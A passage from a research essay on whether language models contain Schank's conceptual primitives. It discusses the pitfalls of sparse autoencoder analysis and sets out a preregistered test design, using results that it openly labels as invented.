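A search through the latents of a large SAE carries the same risk. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by making part of the SAE random. In one version, they fixed the directions of all 73,728 latents at random. The best single latent for a concept, such as the topic of a news story, still identified it with 70 per cent accuracy, the same as in a fully trained SAE. Chance was 50 per cent. In another version, they fixed the encoder at random and trained only the decoder and the activation thresholds,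 and accuracy was 65 per cent.

Their most quoted comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks. Labels scored 0.88 for a partly random SAE and 0.90 for a trained one, but training could still turn each direction in the partly random SAE by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, so that SAE could still learn a lot. With a fully random encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents had label scores above 0.7.

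Causal tests don't necessarily remove the problem. Korznikov and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about what language people speak in Paris. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, and SAEs with random directions still scored 0.57 to 0.62. The method learns which latents to swap, so here too, part of the score came from searching through many candidates.

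People are also selective about which examples they show. The best-known latent is probably the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers at Anthropic strengthened it, their model Claude kept bringing up the bridge and even identified itself as the bridge. The effect was real, but the researchers had trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents, and one striking case is weak evidence about the rest.

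Few latents in a random sample resemble Schank's primitives. Grindrod lists labels for 25 randomly chosen latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, including salt, air conditioning, sports injuries and the "namespace" keyword in code. One label, "descriptions of visual attention or focus", resembles Schank's ATTEND. A sample of 25 gives only a very rough rate, but at one in 25, a dictionary of 16,000 latents would contain more than 600 labels that resemble some primitive. Anyone who searched it for Schank's primitives would soon find many matches, even though most latents resemble none of them.

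The texts used to illustrate a latent also need to be sampled at random. In the one-layer model that Grindrod discusses, one latent activates most strongly on first-person words such as "my". It activates less strongly on words such as "halfway" and "through", and its weakest activations are almost random. A list of its top ten texts would show only the first-person pattern.

To correct for selection, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes repeating the whole analysis on *B* networks that lack the mechanism in question, such as networks with random weights:

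p = (1 + number of these networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

For ATRANS, the researcher would train an SAE on each random network and find that SAE's best match. This would test whether the match depends on training, whereas shuffling the labels tests whether a match could arise for any category. If three of 100 random networks did as well as the real one, *p* would be 4/101, or about 4 per cent. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 5 per cent if none does as well as the real one. Each SAE in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so twenty would take about 240 hours.

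### Several explanations for one network

A match can pass these tests without being the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to enumerate every circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits that could each reproduce the network's answers exactly without the rest of the network. On average, there were about 536 ways to assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons that fitted the neurons' activity.

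They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to look for each one in the network. Both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These are toy networks, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so many different gates agree on all of them. The number of interpretations fell when a network had to compute up to four functions at once. But ambiguity remained in a larger network with richer data, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Its final layers still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

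*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to work through by hand. An input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. For events, X could be whether a transfer took place, with two copies of that fact inside the network. There are three candidate explanations:

| | Ordinary inputs | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
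|---|---|---|---|
| The network | output = X | 1 | 1 |
| Only A matters | output = X | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | output = X | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | output = X | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations fit the ordinary inputs. Preferring the simplest rules out the correct one and leaves the other two tied. The two interventions show which explanation is correct. Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which tests are needed.

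The same thing can happen with rival inventories of primitives. Suppose a network stores two numbers for each event, one for a change of possession and one for a change of place. Their sum and difference contain the same information. One could read the sum as the amount of change and the difference as the field in which it occurs, roughly as Jackendoff might.

| Event | Possession | Place | Sum: change | Difference: field |
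|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over a book | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carrying a book upstairs | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mailing a book | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Linear probes would find either pair of quantities perfectly. Swapping values between "carry" and "hand over" would also support both schemes. Giving "carry" the possession value of "hand over" produces a mailing, as Schank's scheme predicts, and giving it the field value of "hand over" produces a handover, as the other scheme predicts. Swaps with "mail" could distinguish the two schemes. If "mail" receives the field value of "hand over", possession becomes 1.5 and place 0.5, which matches no event in the table.

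SAEs have a similar ambiguity, since different training runs can yield different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if the aim is only to predict and control a network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Wilks could accept that comparison for primitives. But a claim that a network contains Schank's list and not Jackendoff's needs evidence that distinguishes between the two.

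### Does meaning in a language model have parts?

Philosophers have a broader version of this dispute. The feature composition view, as Grindrod calls it, is that a word's meaning in a language model is a combination of features. "King" might combine masculine, royal and leader, each to some degree, and "mail" might combine ATRANS and PTRANS. Holists think instead that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. "Give" would get its meaning partly from being closer to "lend" than to "sneeze".

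Grindrod defends holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its network of similarities to other words rather than on a list of components. Language models place words with similar meanings near each other. On this view, two models can represent a word in the same way, even with different numbers of dimensions, if it has the same neighbours in both.

An SAE rebuilds each activation by adding latents together. This seems to favour composition, but Grindrod argues that pieces can rebuild an activation without being units of meaning. Suppose every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be identical, so one strip could help rebuild many words, but it would not be part of what those words mean. Grindrod concedes that latents, unlike strips, often seem interpretable, and that this is some evidence for composition.

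Latents often don't look like basic meanings. In the one-layer model, four latents were noticeably active on "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", from the opening of *Moby-Dick*: one for forms of "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one associated with first-person words, and one for the body. The first supplies nearly all of the word's meaning. Larger dictionaries don't obviously help, since tens of millions of latents is more than the number of words to explain. Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases, also produces oddities such as a latent for women's names other than "Lily".

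The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had once defended decomposition, raised a further difficulty. If "red" consists of colour plus something else, the remainder should be a possible meaning by itself, but it is hard to say what it could be. Event verbs vary in this respect. Taking ATRANS and PTRANS out of "mail" leaves "by post", which makes sense by itself, but taking ATRANS out of "give" leaves almost nothing.

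Grindrod concludes that latents belong in the same network of similarities as words. This requires a countable set of latents, but a continuous space contains infinitely many directions. Grindrod replies that most directions have no meaning. For example, there is no reason to expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

The evidence from latents counts more strongly against SAEs than against composition. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200, so every activation had separable parts. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, mostly the most common ones, while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An SAE might therefore learn a dictionary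 that looks nothing like a list of basic meanings even if the composition view were true.

Holism also has trouble with the inferences that Schank cared about. "Buy" and "sell" are close in meaning, but the goods move in opposite directions relative to the subject. Grindrod's network of similarities is undirected, so the link between the two verbs does not indicate who ends up with the goods. A holist could reply that the whole pattern of neighbours does. But a neural network that answers the question must still extract the direction of transfer from that pattern, and whatever it extracts would be a candidate for part of an ATRANS. Grindrod also notes that the two views are less opposed than they seem, because every word could be related to every basic meaning.

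### Missing a code that is there

Researchers can make the opposite mistake and conclude that a network lacks a symbolic scheme because no single unit matches it. Suppose the network in the table above has two units, which hold the sum and the difference. The first is active for all three events, so it doesn't distinguish a handover from a trip upstairs. The second is 1 for a handover and 0 for a mailing, although both are transfers of possession. Neither unit corresponds to ATRANS. Yet half the total of the two units is exactly the change of possession:

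handing over: (1 + 1) / 2 = 1

carrying: (1 − 1) / 2 = 0

mailing: (2 + 0) / 2 = 1

A later layer can calculate this with a single weighted sum and apply one rule to every transfer. The network then implements Schank's distinction exactly, but a search for matching units finds none. The same is possible with thousands of units, and Smolensky's tensor products do it for roles and fillers. Even the very large counts by Méloux and colleagues leave out such cases, because their circuit search required each logic gate to correspond to one neuron.

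Failing to find individual units that match the primitives is therefore evidence only against a unit-level match. But searching for distributed codes also makes false matches easier to find. A weighted sum of unit activations still allows far less freedom than the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues tested.

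## Designing a test that could fail

A search that allows single latents, groups of latents and weighted sums will nearly always find something that resembles ATRANS. To learn anything from it, researchers must decide beforehand which results would count against Schank's inventory. The proposed experiment below does this with an open-weight language model, whose activations anyone can record. All of its results are invented.

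The proposal covers ATRANS, PTRANS, PROPEL, MTRANS, MBUILD and INGEST. It leaves out GRASP, ATTEND, SPEAK, MOVE and EXPEL, which Schank described as mainly instruments of other ACTs, as moving a foot is the instrument of kicking. If a network groups events as Schank did, units chosen with one set of verbs should also sort sentences that contain new verbs, and should do so better for Schank's six groups than for six groups from a rival scheme.

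### Sentences that separate the primitive from the wording

"Give", "sell" and "inherit" all describe an ATRANS, but they have little else in common. Selling involves money, and the subject of "inherit" receives something from a person who does nothing. "Tell" shares a sentence pattern with "give" but describes an MTRANS. The test sentences should therefore vary the verb, syntax, topic and language independently of the primitive.

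Objects need the same care, because a latent for food could pass for INGEST. Wine can take part in all six kinds of event:

| Primitive | Family topic, plain sentence | Hospital topic, cleft sentence |
|---|---|---|
| ATRANS | Ann inherited the wine. | It was the nurse who sold the wine. |
| PTRANS | Ann carried the wine. | It was the nurse who moved the wine. |
| PROPEL | Ann pushed the wine. | It was the nurse who threw the wine. |
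| MTRANS | Ann remembered the wine. | It was the nurse who mentioned the wine. |
| MBUILD | Ann imagined the wine. | It was the nurse who considered the wine. |
| INGEST | Ann drank the wine. | It was the nurse who sipped the wine. |

Each primitive has 20 verbs. Each verb appears in both structures, four topics (family, hospital, business and school) and two languages (English and Japanese), which makes 16 sentences per verb and 1,920 in all. Cleft sentences also work with verbs that take no object, such as "walk".

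The researchers divide the 120 verbs into five sets of 24, with four verbs from each primitive in every set. They choose units using four of the sets, test them on the fifth, and repeat until every set has been the test set once. A verb and its translation must be in the same set. Otherwise, a latent chosen using the Japanese verb for "sell" could appear to generalise to a new verb when tested on "sell".

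### Human agreement as the ceiling

If people disagree about which primitive a sentence describes, no network can match all of them. *Image Schemas and Conceptual Dependency Primitives* (Macbeth, Gromann and Hedblom, 2017) describes a study in which 50 people read twelve sentences and chose one of six physical primitives for each. The primitives had numbers instead of names, so that the everyday meaning of a word like "grasp" would not bias anyone. The answers only occasionally differed from the expected ones, as when two people chose PTRANS instead of MOVE for "Kevin crossed his arms" because the location of his arms had changed.

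Agreement was lower when people had to build a whole structure. In *Crowdsourcing a Parallel Corpus for Conceptual Analysis of Natural Language*, Macbeth and Grandic (2017) asked 20 people per sentence to choose a main primitive, its participants and a second primitive that served as its instrument. For "Lisa kicked the ball", 19 of the 20 combined PROPEL with MOVE, although three chose the wrong one as the instrument. For "Amy took a deep breath", only four gave the expected answer, an INGEST by means of a MOVE. The researchers suspect that their description of INGEST caused this, because it mentioned something being forced inside, which did not suit air.

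On average, the answers matched the experts' structures by 65 per cent. Macbeth and Grandic then showed the two-part structures to other people, who tried to guess the original verb. The structures that led to the most accurate guesses matched the experts' by 85 per cent.

Agreement also depends on the inventory. In *Crowdsourcing Image Schemas*, Gromann and Macbeth (2019) asked 100 people to assign one or more of five image schemas to each of twelve sentences. On average, 38 per cent of them chose more than one. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.27 overall, but ranged from 0.76 for "Robert returned home from downtown" to 0.17 for sentences such as "Charles ate a hamburger".

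None of these studies included ATRANS, MTRANS or MBUILD, so the proposal needs new labels. Five people label each sentence using numbered descriptions, and they may choose several primitives or none. The main test keeps only sentences that at least four people label with the same single primitive. Compounds such as "mail" go into a separate test, because Schank intended the primitives as elements to combine, "not category names".

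To find the ceiling, the researchers compare each person's label with the majority of the other four. Suppose that all five people agree on 40 per cent of the remaining sentences and four of the five agree on the rest. The ceiling is then:

0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 80% = 88%

Each rival inventory needs its own ceiling, but the comparison between inventories should use raw scores, so that an inventory doesn't gain from being too vague for people to apply consistently.

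### Choosing the model and dictionary in advance

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides 544 sparse autoencoders, two for each layer of seven Qwen models. Picking the best match among them would make any inventory look better than it is, so the proposal uses only one, the autoencoder for layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-8B with 65,536 latents, 50 of them active at a time. The researchers running the test publish this choice, the sentences, the rival inventories and the thresholds for success before they compare any latents with the labels.

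The choice of model can also follow a rule. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) selected several prominent model families, took the latest release from each and used the largest model that fitted on one graphics processor. Such a rule stops researchers from trying several models and reporting only the one with the most favourable result.

For each sentence, the researchers record each latent's highest value on any word. They then use the training verbs to pick up to four latents for each primitive, adding them one at a time, as Klotz and colleagues did. They assign each test sentence to the primitive whose latents are most active relative to their average on the training sentences. If none of the chosen latents is active, the sentence counts as an error.

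### Rivals of equal size

Every rival classification divides the same 120 verbs into six groups of about 20, because one with more groups could fit individual verbs more closely, and one with fewer would be right more often by chance.

| Inventory | What the verbs in a group share | Verbs likely to be grouped with "sell" |
|---|---|---|
| Schank's primitives | Inferences about what happened | "give", "inherit" |
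| VerbNet classes, merged | Sentence patterns | Verbs that fit "sold Mary the book" |
| FrameNet frames, merged | A type of situation | "buy", "pay", "charge" |
| Clusters of word vectors | Similar surroundings in text | Other verbs common in writing about shops and prices |
| Random groups | Nothing | Any verbs |

VerbNet and FrameNet have far more than six categories, and how researchers merge them can change the result. In *Conceptual Primitive Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing via Natural Language*, Macbeth compares three descriptions of one event, which say that Bob bought a loaf from the store for $1, that the store sold it to him, and that Bob gave the store the dollar and the store gave him the loaf. Schank's scheme represents all three as the same two ATRANS events. FrameNet has separate frames for buying, selling and giving. The buying and selling frames have roles such as Buyer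 and Goods, while the giving frame has Donor and Theme.

According to Macbeth, however, FrameNet also links both commerce frames to the giving frame as special cases. If the researchers merged frames along these links, "buy", "sell" and "give" would form one group, much like ATRANS. If they merged frames that share roles, trade would stay separate from giving. They should choose the rule before looking at any activations, and count the verbs on which the inventories differ. If FrameNet and Schank's inventory differed on 36 of the 120 verbs, Schank's would need to lead by about 33 points on those 36 to lead by 10 points overall.

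### Why beating chance is weak evidence

Any sensible way of grouping verbs by meaning overlaps with any other, so an inventory can do far better than chance even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the network groups verbs exactly as the word-vector clusters do, and each cluster of 20 verbs contains 10 from one primitive and 2 from each of the other five. If the researchers match each cluster to its most common primitive, they classify 60 of the 120 verbs correctly.

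Random groups would classify about 20 of the 120 verbs correctly, with a standard deviation of about four. Schank's inventory therefore scores about ten standard deviations above chance, even though the network contains only the word-vector clusters. Comparing the inventory with its rivals exposes the error, because the word-vector clusters classify all 120 verbs correctly.

Schank's groups must predict something about new verbs that clusters based on similarity of use do not. For example, the clusters can't explain it if "inherit" and "sell" share latents despite occurring in different kinds of text. Schank's groups must pass the same test against each of the other rivals, which account for different ways a network might seem to have his categories. An inventory left out of the comparison could still do better than all of them. Jackendoff's scheme would need a separate test, with events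 such as mailing.

### How many verbs the experiment needs

As with probes, the number of verbs matters more than the number of sentences. If all 16 sentences containing a given verb gave the same result, treating them as separate observations would make the standard error four times too small.

For each verb, the researchers calculate the percentage of sentences classified correctly under Schank's inventory and subtract the percentage under a rival. Suppose they want to detect an average lead of 10 points, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 30 points across verbs. The number of verbs required is:

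n = ((z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>) × standard deviation / lead)²

Here z<sub>α</sub> depends on how strict the test is, and z<sub>β</sub> on how often it should detect a real difference. With VerbNet, FrameNet and the word-vector clusters as rivals, there are three comparisons and three chances of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, which gives 0.0167 and a z<sub>α</sub> of 2.39. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, z<sub>β</sub> is 0.84:

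n = ((2.39 + 0.84) × 30 / 10)² ≈ 94 verbs

With all 120 verbs, the chance rises to about 90 per cent for each comparison. The extra verbs also allow for some to be dropped if people disagree about their labels. The formula treats the verbs as independent, which is only approximately true because the test sets share most of their training verbs.

### Testing use

The researchers also need questions, like those about Ann and Bo, whose answers follow from Schank's inferences. They keep only sentences about which the model already answers correctly, then swap the representation of the event type between sentences with new verbs. Swapping the representations for "gave" and "sold" should not change the model's answer about who has the object, but swapping those for "gave" and "told" should.

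They run each swap in two ways, once with only the chosen latents and once along learned directions that can involve every unit in the layer. They use swaps with random latents and random directions as controls.

### A worked example with invented results

Suppose the experiment produces the scores below. The standard error of each lead is 30/√120, or 2.7 points.

| Inventory | Sentences with new verbs classified correctly (invented) | Schank's lead | p-value |
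|---|---|---|---|
| Schank's primitives | 61% | – | – |
| Word-vector clusters | 54% | 7 points | 0.011 |
| FrameNet, merged | 50% | 11 points | below 0.001 |
| VerbNet, merged | 47% | 14 points | below 0.001 |
| Random groups, average | 17% | 44 points | 0.001 |

The last p-value comes from repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of latents, for 1,000 random groupings. None does as well as Schank's inventory, so *p* is 1/1,001.

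Schank's inventory beats all three rivals, since 0.011 is below the threshold of 0.0167. But if the researchers had tried five layers, they would have made 15 comparisons. The threshold would then have been 0.0033, and the lead over the word-vector clusters would not have been significant. They must therefore choose the layer in advance.

The score is also well below the human ceiling. People beat chance by 71 points (88 minus 17) and the latents by 44, or 62 per cent as much. The average hides large differences between primitives:

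| Primitive | New verbs, correct (invented) |
|---|---|
| ATRANS | 78% |
| INGEST | 76% |
| PTRANS | 74% |
| MTRANS | 70% |
| PROPEL | 48% |
| MBUILD | 20% |

With 20 verbs per primitive and a correction for six tests, a primitive has to beat chance by about 18 points. MBUILD falls well short, so these results would support a claim about only five of the six primitives. If most MBUILD sentences activated the MTRANS latents, that would fit Balogh's library, which has one operator for gaining knowledge. The researchers would need new verbs to test this idea, because it came from the results.

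Swapping the chosen latents, however, changes the model's answers as predicted in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for random latents. Swapping along the learned directions does so in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for random directions.

### What each outcome would allow one to say

| Outcome | Results | Justified claim | Claim that would go too far |
|---|---|---|---|
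| Decodable only | A probe classifies new verbs, but no small group of latents matches and no swap works. | The activations contain enough information to tell these events apart. | The network groups events as Schank did. |
| Matched but unused | Latents fit Schank's inventory better than every rival, but neither kind of swap works. | Compression finds units that correspond to Schank's categories. | The network uses these units to draw inferences. |
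| Used but spread over many units | Swaps along learned directions work, but swaps of a few latents do not. | The network uses a distinction like Schank's. | The network has an ATRANS unit. |
| A rival fits better | A rival beats Schank's inventory by more than the threshold. | The rival describes the network's groups better. | Schank's lead over chance supports the primitives. |
| No inventory fits | No inventory beats random groups on any test. | None of these inventories describes what the method found in this layer. | The network has no event categories. |
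| Matched and used | Latents fit Schank's inventory best, and swapping them changes the answers to new questions about new verbs. | This network has counterparts of the primitives that passed. | Every network must have them. |

The invented results belong in the third row because the latents match Schank's categories better than the rivals do, but the model's answers hardly depend on those latents. The researchers could conclude that Qwen3-8B uses a distinction between transfers of possession and transfers of information, represented across many units, but not that Schank's primitives exist as individual parts of the network.

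If the word-vector clusters had scored 60 per cent instead of 54, Schank's inventory would lead by only one point, too little to tell which of the two inventories did better. The researchers would then need more verbs that the two inventories group differently, since more sentences with the same verbs would not help much.

Qwen3-8B is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so even the strongest outcome would need to be repeated on other models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) makes one such test fairly easy because it provides trained dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

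### What researchers can already use

Much of the software for such a test already exists. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page includes code for loading its dictionaries with the SAELens library. Bondielli and colleagues published the code and data for their study of parts of speech. Researchers could adapt the study by replacing parts of speech with primitives and holding out whole verbs.

Balogh's templates supply 15 verbs, including "give", "sell", "donate" and "steal" for ATRANS, but none for PROPEL. For the FrameNet rival, *FrameEOL* (2025) provides a way to group verbs into frames with language models, tested in English and Japanese. Its best English results came from training on labelled frames, so those vectors aren't evidence of how an unmodified model groups events. They could help assign frames to verbs that FrameNet doesn't cover.

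The labels would be fairly cheap. Five labels for each of 1,920 sentences make 9,600 judgements. Macbeth and Grandic paid $0.20 for a one-word answer about a sentence. At that rate the labels would cost $1,920, although labellers who read Japanese might cost more.

The researchers would have to write the remaining sentences and the questions about inferences and merge the rival inventories. They would also have to train their own dictionaries for the control networks with random layers, since *Qwen-Scope* covers only trained models.
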